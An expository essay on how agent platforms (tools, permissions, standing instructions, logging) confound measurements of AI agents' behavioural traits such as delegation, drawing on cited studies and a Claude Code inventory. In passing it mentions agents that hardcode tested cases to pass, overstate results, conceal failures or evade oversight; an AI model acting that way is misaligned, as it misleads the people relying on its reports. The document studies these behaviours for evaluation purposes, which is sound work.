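# Holding agent platform capabilities constant when comparing behavioural traits of AI agents

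## What a platform permits and what an agent tends to do

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through a surrounding program. The model writes text, including requests to run a command or open a file. The program carries out those requests and returns the results, and this repeats until the task ends. People who use several agents often describe them as they would colleagues, saying that one plans before it acts, another hands work to helpers, and a third announces success too early. A tendency like this is a trait if it recurs across tasks and distinguishes one agent, or one model, from another. Traits are hard to measure because the surrounding program determines much of what an agent can do, and agents from different companies usually come with different programs.

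Suppose an evaluator wants to know how readily a model delegates, meaning how often it starts a second agent, or sub-agent, to do part of its work. The evaluator runs the model on 100 tasks in a product that has a tool for starting sub-agents, and the model uses it in 60 of the runs. When the model does the same tasks in a product without the tool, it starts no sub-agents. The 60-point difference comes from the products, because the model and tasks are the same. If each product had been tested with a different model, the results would look like a difference in how readily the models delegate.

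The numbers are hypothetical, but the set-up is ordinary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, an operator can leave the Agent tool, which starts sub-agents, off an agent's tool list. The chat interface Open WebUI comes with sub-agents switched off, and an administrator has to enable them, according to the *Sub-agents* page of its documentation.

A platform can also change how often an agent does something without preventing it entirely. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a test of how well models keep to banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each pairing of model and set-up. qwen3.8-flash-next got 93.6% of cases right when a reviewer step checked its work, and 82.1% when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. It ranked first of four models in one set-up and last in the other, though the confidence intervals of models next to each other in the ranking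 overlapped.

### One turn of an agent's loop

The model is only the trained language model. The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into planning, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. It reserves the word "scaffold" for additional software that supplies tools, memory and other services, whereas many papers call the harness itself a scaffold. The platform is the harness together with the tools, permissions, standing instructions, budgets and services an agent runs with. An agent is a model running on a platform, so one model on two platforms makes two agents.

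Anthropic illustrates the loop with a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. The platform is involved at several points in the turn when the model edits the file.

Before the model writes anything, the harness assembles its context: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request), definitions of the available tools, and the conversation so far. The platform thus determines which tools are described to the model and what advice it receives on using them. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's coding product Codex adds, among other things, a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands run), rules on when to ask for permission, instructions collected from the user's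 files, and the working directory. Codex also has base instructions written for particular models, which it uses unless the user's configuration names another file. An evaluator who changes only the model in Codex may therefore change the standing instructions too.

The model then chooses how to respond, in this case by making an edit and then running a test. A platform setting still influences this choice, because the effort level in Claude Code controls how much reasoning the model does.

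Next the harness checks each requested tool call against the permission rules, then runs it, blocks it or holds it for a person's approval. Operators can also attach hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in the loop and can alter or stop a call. A refused call can change the rest of a run, because the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

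The results go back into the context for the next turn. When the context nears its limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An agent that seems to disregard an early instruction may no longer have that instruction in its context.

The loop normally ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. GitHub likewise says that its Copilot CLI executes the model's tool requests and that the model determines when the loop stops. Limits on turns or spending can end the loop sooner. With a cap of two turns, the auth.ts run would have ended before the edit, and an evaluator scoring persistence would have marked the model down for a stop that the platform imposed.

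A run produces a trajectory, the full record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Anyone who measures traits from behaviour works from that record, or from whatever part of it the platform keeps.

### Ability, platform capability and disposition

An ability is what a model can do when it tries and has the means. A platform capability is something the platform lets a model do, such as access the web, store lasting memories or start sub-agents. A disposition, which many papers call a propensity, is what a model tends to do when it has several options.

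Delegation involves an ability, a platform capability and a disposition, as OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* shows. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work among sub-agents that run in parallel, which is an ability. The model can use this ability only if a developer builds a multi-agent system into the harness or turns on the one that OpenAI hosts, where a single setting makes the main agent "eligible" to start sub-agents. That setting is a platform capability. OpenAI also warns that the model "may delegate less often than desired", which describes a disposition.

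The warning is relative to a developer's wishes and includes no rate. OpenAI adds that the model responds well to prompts about how and when to delegate, so any disposition it has holds only under a particular set of instructions. A run without sub-agents, viewed alone, could result from a lack of any of the three.

Much of the literature uses "capability" to mean what a model can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) follows that usage and contrasts capabilities with propensities, which are what a subject tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives propensities a mathematical form.

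European regulation makes the same distinctions. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary tool that helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "model capabilities, model propensities, model affordances, and contextual factors" as potential sources of systemic risk. Capabilities include "capabilities to use tools", and affordances include "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)". The chapter defines propensities as inclinations or tendencies to exhibit some behaviours or patterns, such as hallucination and collusion with other AI systems. An agent's skill at directing sub-agents, its access to them and its tendency to use them therefore fall under separate headings.

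The chapter uses "capability" to mean ability in the sense above. Its "affordance" is close to platform capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the degree of human oversight as an example, and a coding agent's permission settings largely determine that degree.

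The chapter's categories only roughly match the distinction between what a platform permits and what an agent tends to do. Its heading for affordances also covers other sources of risk, such as the number of users and the model's release strategy. It lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, though a model that fails because a task is too hard for it shows a limit of ability. The chapter is more exact about measurement, committing companies to evaluations that match the expected context of use, such as by using "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". A provider that tests a model for risky tendencies therefore has to consider the platform too.

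### Four routes from platform to measurement

A platform can affect a behavioural measurement by what it permits, what it instructs, what it triggers and what it records.

A platform's capabilities limit how often a behaviour can occur. The 0 in the opening example is a structural zero, meaning a count of zero that arises because the platform made the behaviour impossible. An opportunity is a point in a run at which the behaviour was possible. The runs on the second product contained no opportunities to delegate, so the delegation rate there is zero out of zero, which is undefined, and the evaluator learns nothing about the model from it.

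A platform that limits a behaviour without banning it sets a maximum on the counts. Claude Code by default lets 20 sub-agents run at once, in up to three layers, while OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page of the Codex documentation, gives defaults of six open threads and one layer. An agent that lacks a tool may still be able to produce the behaviour another way. For example, Anthropic describes a code-reviewing sub-agent that lacks both file-editing tools but can still change files through the command line. A count of zero is therefore structural only if the platform blocks every way of producing the behaviour.

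Instructions affect how often a model uses a capability that its platform provides. In Claude Code, the model delegates on its own when a task matches a sub-agent's written description, and Anthropic advises operators who want more delegation to include a phrase such as "use proactively" in that description. According to the Codex documentation, Codex by default starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks. On a later page, OpenAI says the request can also come from project or skill instructions, and describes a setting called Ultra at which ChatGPT delegates without being asked. Ultra also raises reasoning effort to its maximum, so comparing it with a lower setting changes both reasoning effort and the delegation instructions.

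If someone gives Claude Code and Codex the same tasks, leaves Codex on its documented default, and never mentions sub-agents, a large gap in delegation would be unsurprising whatever the two models' own tendencies. If Codex never delegated, whether that was structural would depend on how the product enforces its rule, because withholding a tool makes delegation impossible, while an instruction only discourages it.

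A platform triggers behaviour when it starts an action that the model did not choose, or leaves the model only one way to act. A timer may wake an agent to check on a job, a harness may retry a failed call, and a workflow may force a review before the final answer. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that runs a linter, a program that looks for errors in code, after every file edit. An evaluator who counted checks per edit would mistake the operator's configuration for diligence by the model. In some Claude Code sessions, the main agent has no tool for reading web pages and reaches them through a built-in sub-agent, so each page it reads can add to a count of how often it delegates.

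Triggered actions are not always the majority. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models across harnesses, found that models themselves started almost all repairs of failed steps. The outcome often depended on whether the harness returned the failure as feedback the model could use.

How a platform records behaviour also affects what an evaluator can measure. Anthropic counts each pass through the loop as a turn, so the auth.ts example takes four turns. Bolin counts everything between a user's message and the agent's reply as one turn, so the same work in Codex would count as one. Claude Code keeps sub-agents' transcripts in separate files and returns only each sub-agent's final response to the main conversation. Its basic usage figure covers only the main agent, so the more an agent delegates, the more of its usage an evaluator relying on that figure would miss. Codex receives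 the model's reasoning as a summary with encrypted content attached, which leaves less text to analyse than on a platform that stores the reasoning in full. Researchers also filter the records. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives traits from published trajectories but excludes multi-agent runs, which removes most of the evidence about delegation that the trajectories could provide.

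### Confounding

Two possible causes are confounded when they vary together, so that the data cannot show which produced the effect. Model and platform are confounded whenever each model runs only in its own developer's product. Write r(A, 1) for the rate at which model A delegates on platform 1. If A runs only on platform 1 and B only on platform 2, the observed gap has two parts:

r(A, 1) − r(B, 2) = [r(A, 1) − r(B, 1)] + [r(B, 1) − r(B, 2)]

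The left-hand bracket is the difference between the models on platform 1, and the right-hand bracket is the difference the platforms make to model B. Nobody has run B on platform 1, so r(B, 1) is unknown and the gap could divide between the brackets in any proportion. In the opening example, A and B are the same model, so the left-hand bracket is zero and the right-hand bracket is the full 60 points. Running more tasks would measure the 60 and the 0 more precisely but would not show how the gap divides.

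The platform can greatly affect an agent's results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites six leading models that scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro when they shared one harness. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness raised Grok 4's score by 14 to 16 points. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, and both figures measure task success rather than behavioural traits.

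Working style may depend on the harness even more. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models on three harnesses and found a fortyfold gap in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per solved task, while paired differences in pass rate stayed within 8 points. Each harness also had its own pattern of failures with both models. An evaluator who had seen only one model per harness could easily have mistaken that pattern for a trait of the model.

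### Who measures traits, and why

Confounding matters to developers because they measure traits to see whether a new version of a model behaves differently from the last, and the platform may change between versions too. Claude Code, for instance, can let the model start a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation, on its own initiative. Anthropic made this the default in interactive terminal sessions with Claude Code 2.1.232 and more widely with version 2.1.302. A rise in delegation across those releases could come from the new default even if the model had not changed.

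Evaluators who compare safety-relevant tendencies, such as overstating results or evading oversight, usually want to isolate the model's own contribution, because other companies will build the same model into platforms the evaluator never sees. Someone choosing between Claude Code and Codex, however, will get the model and the platform together. If one product delegates more because of its default instructions, that is still a real difference between the products.

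## Say whose trait is measured and define it by choices

The buyer of a product and the evaluator of a model can reach opposite conclusions about which of two models delegates more, and both can be right. The hypothetical table below shows the share of runs in which each model starts a sub-agent. Model A's developer ships it on platform 1, and model B's developer ships it on platform 2.

| | Platform 1 (A's own) | Platform 2 (B's own) | Average |
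|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Model B | 50% | 40% | 45% |

On platform 1, A delegates more often than B, by 10 points. Averaged over the two platforms, B delegates more often, by 5 points. As shipped, A delegates 60% of the time and B 40%. "A delegates more than B" could refer to any of these comparisons, and each needs a different experiment.

To support a claim about one platform, an evaluation runs the models it compares on that platform and draws no conclusion about others. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 models and 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. All the models had the same system prompt and the same four tools, for searching the web, running Python, asking the user a question and submitting an answer. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions when information was missing, while Qwen and Google's models often left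 them unstated. A different system prompt could change this result, for instance by telling every model to list its assumptions.

For a claim about a range of platforms, the evaluator runs every model on several of them, names them, and states each one's weight in the average. Those weights can decide the result. If platform 1 gets 80% of the weight because most users are there, A leads by 52% to 48%. Zhao and colleagues make such a claim across 50 harnesses, though those were whichever ones people had used in published runs.

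To support a claim about shipped products, the evaluator tests each model in its own product at the default settings. The model's effects can't be separated from the platform's, but this isn't a problem because the claim is about the whole product. The result applies only to the versions tested.

### Whether the trait belongs to the model

Researchers disagree about whether the model is the right thing to describe. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that the relevant unit is the "agent-in-environment", because behaviour cannot be cleanly separated from its context. They start from cases where a score hides a difference in behaviour, such as two agents that fix a bug and pass every test, one by repairing the underlying fault and the other by hardcoding the cases that the tests check. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at their actions and vary the conditions.

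An earlier study by the same team altered prices, ratings and nudges on a shopping site and found that agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all of them. The team also cites work on reinforcement learning in which two supposedly equivalent versions of a task ranked the same algorithms differently. If platforms also change how models rank, no ranking of models holds on every platform.

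Zhao and colleagues conclude instead that an agent's behavioural profile is "a property of the model itself". They began with 318 measurable features of how agents act and write, and subtracted an estimated effect of the task and the harness from each one before filtering them. Of the 318 features, 179 gave stable values for the same model on the same task, 118 of those also ordered the models similarly from task to task, and 79 of those 118 also separated the models from one another.

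None of the filters tests whether the models keep the same order across harnesses, and neither does the subtraction, because it removes the same amount for every model on a given harness. In the table above, moving from platform 1 to platform 2 lowers A's rate by 40 points and B's by 10, so no single correction fits both. The study therefore gives good evidence that models still differ once a harness's average effect is removed, but much weaker evidence that a model keeps its profile on a new platform.

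Song and colleagues provide some evidence that the trait belongs to the model. They built profiles from one half of their tasks and matched them against profiles from the other half. The match was the right model 90% of the time and the right model family every time. They also trained Gemma 4 12B on the trajectories of Claude Opus 5. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, its similarity to Opus went from 0.604 to 0.601 with one training method and 0.607 with another. A profile that changes so little under training looks like a property of the model. But the platform was the same throughout, so this evidence doesn't show what happens when the platform changes either.

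The two camps could settle much of this by experiment. Both can accept that a rate depends on the model and the platform, but they disagree about whether the models keep the same order when the platform changes. "A trait of the model" is fair shorthand if the order holds, but if it flips, as in the table, the trait belongs to the combination of model and platform. The answer may differ between delegating and planning. Running several models on several platforms shows how much of the variation in each behaviour is associated with differences between models.

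### Counting choices

Whichever claim the evaluator makes, a raw rate mixes how often an agent could do something with how often it did it when it could:

observed rate = share of runs with the opportunity × share of those runs in which the agent took it

In another hypothetical pair, each agent has 100 runs. Agent A's platform offers sub-agents in 90 runs, and A uses them in 27 of those. Agent B's platform offers them in 40 runs, and B uses them in 24 of those.

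| | Opportunity | Choice rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Agent B | 40% | 60% | 24% |

B is the readier delegator, because only the choice rate describes a disposition and B's is twice A's, even though A's raw rate is slightly higher.

If B's platform offered sub-agents as often as A's does, B would delegate in 54% of runs, provided it chose to delegate at the same rate in the extra runs. That rate might differ if, for example, an administrator had switched sub-agents on for B only when a job was large. B's 60% would then be a rate for large jobs, while A's 30% would be a rate for jobs of all sizes. The evaluator should compare choice rates on the same tasks, or at least on tasks of the same kind.

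The evaluator also has to decide what counts as an opportunity before looking at what the agent did. An evaluator who counts a chance to delegate only when an agent delegates will find a choice rate of 100% for every agent. Song and colleagues handle this with written rules. They describe behaviour on 23 axes, and each candidate axis they drafted had a condition under which it did not apply. One axis concerns what an agent does when the user's requirements cannot all be met. A run without such a conflict offers no evidence about that axis, and in the profiles they present, they leave such runs out and recalculate the percentages from the rest.

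### Opportunities the agent makes for itself

This gets harder when the agent's own actions create the opportunities. Suppose one agent splits a job into ten pieces and delegates two of them, while another splits the same job into two pieces and delegates one. The second agent delegates a larger share of its pieces (50% against 20%), but the first starts twice as many sub-agents per job. The two are equal if the measure is the share of runs with any delegation.

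The problem also arises in *AgentHabit*, a real benchmark in which a simulated user reads the agent's answer and then accepts it, asks for changes or leaves. One axis concerns how agents present their corrections. An agent whose first answer satisfies the user has less need to correct anything, so more of the evidence on that axis probably comes from agents with weaker first answers.

What to count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator worried about cost or oversight cares about the total number of sub-agents, however they arise. That evaluator can define an opportunity to delegate by conditions that hold before the agent acts: the tool is available, the budget allows its use, and the task has parts that can run separately. The agent's habit of splitting jobs then counts as part of its tendency to delegate.

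An evaluator who wants to measure how readily an agent hands over an available piece of work should count its choices at each point where it could do so. The two agents may still be deciding about very different pieces. The evaluator can remove that difference by starting every model from the same saved point in a run, with the job already split into five parts. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because each model continues a plan it did not make. In every case, I would report both the number of opportunities and the choice rate, because a reader given only their product could not recover them.

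### Dispositions as positions on a scale

A choice rate treats a disposition as a frequency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* treats it as a position on a scale, which the researchers infer from the questions a model gets right and wrong. Their starting point is the usual curve for ability in test theory. A model of ability θ, facing a question of difficulty b, succeeds with probability

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

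The constant a sets how steeply the curve rises. More ability always helps.

Too much of a disposition can hurt a model's performance, and so can too little. One of the paper's examples offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious model takes the certain $10, a reckless one takes the chance of $500, and only a model between them picks the best option, the chance of $30. The paper uses the term "ideal band" for the range in which a model is likely to succeed. For this question, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion.

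The bi-logistic formula produces such a band by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = K · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ))

Here l and u are the lower and upper edges of the band, r is half its width, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and K = 1/σ(a′r)². These adjustments make success certain in the middle of the band and bring it close to 50% at the edges. With a band from −2 to 4 and a = 1, a model at 1 always succeeds, a model at −2 succeeds 52% of the time and a model at −4 only 6%. As u rises without limit, the falling curve drops out, leaving the ability curve.

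To place a model on the scale, the researchers find the θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. They keep the questions easy so that mistakes reflect disposition more than ability. Every model also sees every option, so it always has the opportunity to choose any of them.

The study tested twelve models on four dispositions: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. Each model answered about 250 questions per disposition without a system prompt, and again under seven system prompts graded from −3 to +3. The correlation between the level in the prompt and the measured level was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 pairings of model and disposition. For introversion, only four of the twelve models reached 0.9. A high correlation shows that a model's measured level rises with the level in the prompt, but not by how much.

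The measured dispositions also slightly improved predictions of success on other questions. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer correctly, first from the abilities each question demands, then with the dispositions added. They scored it by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On six existing benchmarks, adding dispositions raised the score by 0.019 when the classifier's training data excluded the benchmark, and by a negligible 0.0015 when the data included it. The models answered questions rather than working as agents, and the paper leaves agents for later work.

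### Standing instructions move the measurement

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to 28 dispositions, including risk aversion, cooperativeness and need for power, with a total of 8,376 questions. Each question has three options and separates two neighbouring levels of the scale. To measure a model, a researcher uses system prompts to shift it from −3 to +3, scores its answers and estimates θ.

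The battery provides test materials but does not place any model on its scales. Its bands are also rough. One language model wrote the questions and gave each an intended band, and another assigned bands without seeing the first set. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of questions and were within one level at both ends on 83.2%. One level is a large gap on a seven-level scale, so small differences between models would need other evidence.

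The method uses system prompts to shift a model's disposition, and a platform's standing instructions are also a system prompt. A coding product that tells its model to be cautious, to finish without asking or to delegate only on request may therefore change the disposition the evaluator wants to measure. Leaving the system prompt empty does not avoid this, because an empty prompt is another condition to report and may be one in which nobody uses the model.

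Giving every model the same instructions helps, but those instructions can still affect models differently. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, the correlation between prompted and measured introversion was 0.99 for Llama 3.3 and 0.12 for the model listed as Nemo. A shared prompt about sociability would shift Llama 3.3 predictably, but would shift Nemo erratically or hardly at all.

Behaviours also differ in how much instructions change them. Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each axis, and the average rate of those behaviours rose from 3.6% to 23.0%. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, while citing sources throughout an answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. An evaluator can check how sensitive a trait is to instructions by measuring it under two or three plausible sets of them and seeing whether the models rank in the same order.

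### Consistency across situations

Psychologists had this argument about people long before it arose for agents. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* traces one side to Walter Mischel's 1968 claim that behaviour in one situation seldom correlates with behaviour in another above 0.30 or 0.40. Defenders of personality replied that a fuller review of the evidence would give a higher correlation. By the time Mischel and Shoda published *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* in 1995, psychologists widely accepted that the correlations were low but not zero.

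An average over many situations can be reliable even when behaviour correlates only weakly between any two of them. If that pairwise correlation is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between two averages over k situations each as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.3, averages over ten situations correlate at 0.81 and averages over three at 0.56. Zhao and colleagues kept features whose average correlation between tasks was at least 0.3, so a feature near that threshold could rank models well over many tasks and still predict poorly on any one new task. A reliable average is harder to get across platforms, because an evaluator can easily find ten tasks but will rarely run ten platforms.

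Mischel and Shoda thought averaging also throws away information. They drew on a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded behaviour separately for five situations, such as a peer teasing the child or an adult giving a warning. The researchers compared each child with the others in the same situation. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the rest when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer made a friendly approach. This child's pattern across situations correlated at 0.89 between two separate sets of occasions. For another child, the correlation was 0.49.

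The procedure suits agents well. An evaluator can compare each model with the others on the same platform, then check whether its pattern of highs and lows recurs in new runs. A model may consistently delegate more than its rivals on one platform and less on another, and averaging across platforms would hide this. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) provides some evidence that language models have such patterns. It reports consistent links between situation and behaviour, based on an analysis of models' neurons, but it covers the expression of personality, which is different from how a coding agent uses its tools.

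### Situational strength

In the same literature, researchers also predict that differences between people will narrow in strong situations, where the right action is clear, and have room to show in weak ones. *Dissecting Situational Strength* (Dalal, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of traffic lights. Nearly everyone stops at red, so red reveals little about a driver. At yellow, daring drivers speed up and cautious ones brake.

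Psychologists have long claimed that people's behaviour varies less in strong situations, but *The Strong Situation Hypothesis* (Cooper and Withey, 2009) found that the evidence was weaker than the claim's popularity suggested. *Revisiting situational strength* (Li, Balliet and colleagues, 2024) has since provided better support. It pooled 301 results from 25,670 people in experiments on cooperation and found that behaviour did vary less in strong situations.

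Meyer, Dalal and Hermida's *A Review and synthesis of situational strength in the organizational sciences* divides situational strength into constraints, clarity, consistency and consequences. Constraints clearly correspond to an agent's tool list and permissions, clarity to how explicit its instructions are, and consistency to whether the system prompt agrees with the user's project files. Consequences are harder to place, because an agent doesn't lose pay or a job for a bad decision, and a prompt that mentions high stakes works more like another instruction.

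Platform constraints differ in kind from traffic rules because they can make an action impossible, which produces a structural zero. A driver can still run a red light, so an observer learns something from the few who do.

The central prediction, that giving models the same explicit instructions brings their behaviour closer together, holds only in part. *AgentHabit* tested it on two sizes of Gemma 4. Their use of decorative symbols converged, rising from 16.5% and 3.2% to 98.4% and 96.5%. Their guidance about next steps diverged, from 0.3% and 0.5% to 45.0% and 22.9%. An instruction removes the difference between two models when both follow it nearly every time, but it can create one when they follow it only sometimes. If two models diverge under a firm instruction, the difference may be in how well they obey it, so an evaluator should run them without the instruction before calling the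 divergence a trait.

### Trait activation

Situational strength affects all traits at once, while trait activation concerns the cues that bring out a particular trait. Tett and Burnett (2003), in *A personality trait-based interactionist model of job performance*, distinguish five features of a job that affect how a trait is expressed: demands, distracters, constraints, releasers and facilitators.

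Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, tested both ideas on published studies of job performance. All five main personality traits predicted performance better in jobs where people had discretion over how they worked, as situational strength implies. Extraversion predicted performance better in jobs that required social skills, as trait activation implies.

Part of the explanation for people is that they may try harder when a job rewards their natural tendencies. The point about cues applies to agents without that assumption, and it affects which tasks to choose. Tasks too small to divide will show little about delegation, and tasks in which everything works will show little about whether an agent overstates its results.

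The platform can also remove a cue from the task. Suppose two models call the same unreliable service, but one platform silently retries failed calls while the other reports each failure to the model. The model on the retrying platform sees fewer failures, so it has fewer to admit or conceal. To compare how honestly the two models report their work, the evaluator should count the failures each model saw, which may be far fewer than the failures that occurred.

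## List what each platform permits, instructs and records

An evaluator can count a model's chances to delegate, or the failures visible to it, only after finding out what the platform offered the model and what it withheld. Evaluators need a list of both, made before any run and kept with the results. Those who make the list afterwards will tend to look only for differences that explain a result they have already seen.

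The inventory needs a column for each pairing of model and platform, because one product may treat two models differently. For each item, the evaluator records the setting, what controls it (the model, user, operator or harness) and the evidence for it (documentation, a captured request or a test). The table below lists the items and fills them in for Claude Code. The entries come mainly from the 23 November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and the 5 December version of its tools reference page. The newest release those pages mention is 2.1.319.

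| Item | Question | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What can each model do, and through which tools? | Reading, editing, running commands and web access; on macOS and Linux, file searches go through the command line |
| Sub-agents | How deep, how many at once, and who starts them? | Three layers, 20 at once and no cap on the total; the model decides, or the user names one |
| Sub-agents' model | Which model does the delegated work? | Usually the main agent's; some built-in sub-agents use another |
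| Permissions | Who approves an action? | Terminal sessions start in a mode where a classifier decides most requests |
| Memory | What carries over from earlier runs? | The main agent saves memories automatically; a sub-agent does so only if its definition says so |
| Compaction | When does the harness shorten the context? | Automatically, as the context fills; sub-agents' transcripts record each time |
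| Budgets | What caps turns, time, searches or spending? | Optional turn limit for each sub-agent; 200 web searches in an interactive terminal session |
| Stopping | What ends or prolongs a run, apart from the model? | A turn limit ends a sub-agent's run; after some cut-off responses, the harness prompts it to continue |
| Standing instructions | What does the model read before the task? | A system prompt that varies by model, plus project files; most sub-agents get a prompt of their own |
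| Logging | What does the record keep, where and for how long? | Sub-agents' transcripts sit in separate files, which the product deletes after 30 days by default |

Several of these entries could distort the measurement of a trait that seems unrelated to them. Claude Code has dedicated search tools by default on Windows but not on macOS or Linux. An evaluator who measured thoroughness by counting calls to those tools would rate the same model as thorough on Windows and careless on macOS or Linux. It is safer to list each capability with every tool that provides it.

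Automatic memory can link runs that the evaluator treats as independent. If an agent saves notes about a code repository in its first run, it may read fewer files in the second. Over a hundred runs, the agent would then seem to become less careful, when it was only relying on its earlier notes. The evaluator can switch this memory off or start every run from a clean copy of the machine.

Delegation also affects other traits, such as how often an agent asks for clarification. In Claude Code, forks are the only sub-agents that have the tool for asking the user a question. An agent that hands most of its work to sub-agents without this tool therefore has fewer chances to ask, and could look less inclined to do so than an agent that works alone.

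The row for the sub-agents' model matters whenever a study attributes a whole run to one model. In a Claude Fable 5 session, the built-in sub-agent that explores code may run on an Opus model, depending on how the user connects to Anthropic. The sub-agent that reads web pages runs by default on Haiku, a smaller model. So a careless search in a "Fable" run may come from a different model. Claude Code has two settings that put nearly all sub-agents on one chosen model.

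### What "supports sub-agents" can mean

A yes or no in the row for sub-agents would leave out most of what an evaluator needs. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) shows that the usual labels for coding agents have the same problem. Under those labels, an agent that searches a tree of candidate fixes and one that simply retries until the tests pass are both "tool-using, planning, reflective". Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, each at a fixed version, and described them on 12 dimensions, which cover how the agent decides what to do next, how it reaches and runs code, and how it manages context, stored state and models.

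The number of tools ranged from 0 in Aider, where the user does the navigating, to 37 in Moatless Tools. But every agent that let the model act by itself could read, search, edit and run code. The agents differed much more in how they shortened a long context, and Rombaut counted seven strategies for this. Five of the 13 agents supported sub-agents, but they differed in how much choice they left the model.

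Current products vary in the same way. For four of them, the table shows what is required for a sub-agent to start, and what a run without sub-agents could therefore mean. The entries for Codex and Open WebUI come from the documentation discussed earlier. The Cursor entry comes from *`Task` tool not found*, a post on the company's forum. The post recommends Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as alternatives, so it is probably about a year old, and the product may have changed since.

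| Product | What has to happen first | What a run without sub-agents could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The model judges that a task fits a sub-agent's description, or the user asks | The model chose not to delegate, or followed an instruction not to |
| Codex | The user or a project file asks, or the Ultra setting is on | Nobody asked |
| Open WebUI | An administrator switches sub-agents on | The feature was off, so the zero is structural |
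| Cursor | The session uses a model other than Composer 1 | Cursor's automatic mode picked Composer 1, so the zero is structural |

Only the Claude Code row describes a default that relies largely on the model's own judgement, and even then the operator writes the descriptions the model judges by. Few operators seem to define custom sub-agents, which were rare in a survey of 2,926 GitHub repositories cited by Rombaut. An evaluator who wants to describe ordinary use should therefore start from the built-in sub-agents.

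For every behaviour in the inventory, the evaluator has to ask whether the model or the platform decides it. Rombaut contrasts a project file that says "always run tests before committing", which the model can disobey, with a harness whose loop runs the tests after each attempted repair. The evaluator can learn something about the model from a count of test runs only in the first case.

### Layers outside the product

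A product's documentation is unlikely to mention differences that arise in the interaction between the harness and the model, or in the outside world. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists such sources of variance. It covers ability scores, but most of its examples would also affect a measured trait.

The company that serves the model may filter requests. A prompt that runs through OpenAI's own interface can fail on Microsoft's Azure service, which applies its own content policy to the same model. In a log, that failure could look like a refusal by the model. With open-weight models, the same weights can also behave differently depending on the software that runs them, and a small difference at one decision can change the rest of the run.

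Tool definitions also have to satisfy each provider's rules. OpenAI's interface rejects a parameter type that Google's accepts, so an evaluator may have to write two versions of the same tool. If a model has no built-in format for tool calls, the harness extracts them from its text, and some harnesses do this more strictly than others. Suppose two models each try to start a sub-agent in 40 of 100 runs, and one of them misplaces a comma in 10 of those calls. A strict harness would log 30 delegations for that model and 40 for the other, while a lenient one would log 40 for both.

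Live websites change between runs. When researchers rebuilt the web-browsing benchmark BrowseComp on saved pages, many of the original answers had changed or become unreachable. So an agent tested in June may have had more reason to report failure than one tested in March.

The inventory therefore needs four more rows: the provider and its filters, the engine and its settings, the tool definitions with the rules for reading tool calls, and the date or snapshot of any outside data. It should also include the full text of the standing instructions, because even their length varies widely. Zhu and colleagues compare a harness that has about 200 words of instructions with one that has about 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure. A model that plans under the longer instructions may only be following them.

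### The case of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code

Claude Code 2.1.219, which introduced Claude Opus 5, came out on 24 July 2026. The same day, Elaye Karstadt filed GitHub issue 80988. According to its title, this version inserts the sentence "Do not call the AgentTool unless the user requested it" for Opus 5 only, and the sentence overrides users' delegation policies with no way to opt out. Mercer (2026), in *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents?*, noted that the issue was still open on 31 July and advised readers to treat it as a reported diagnosis.

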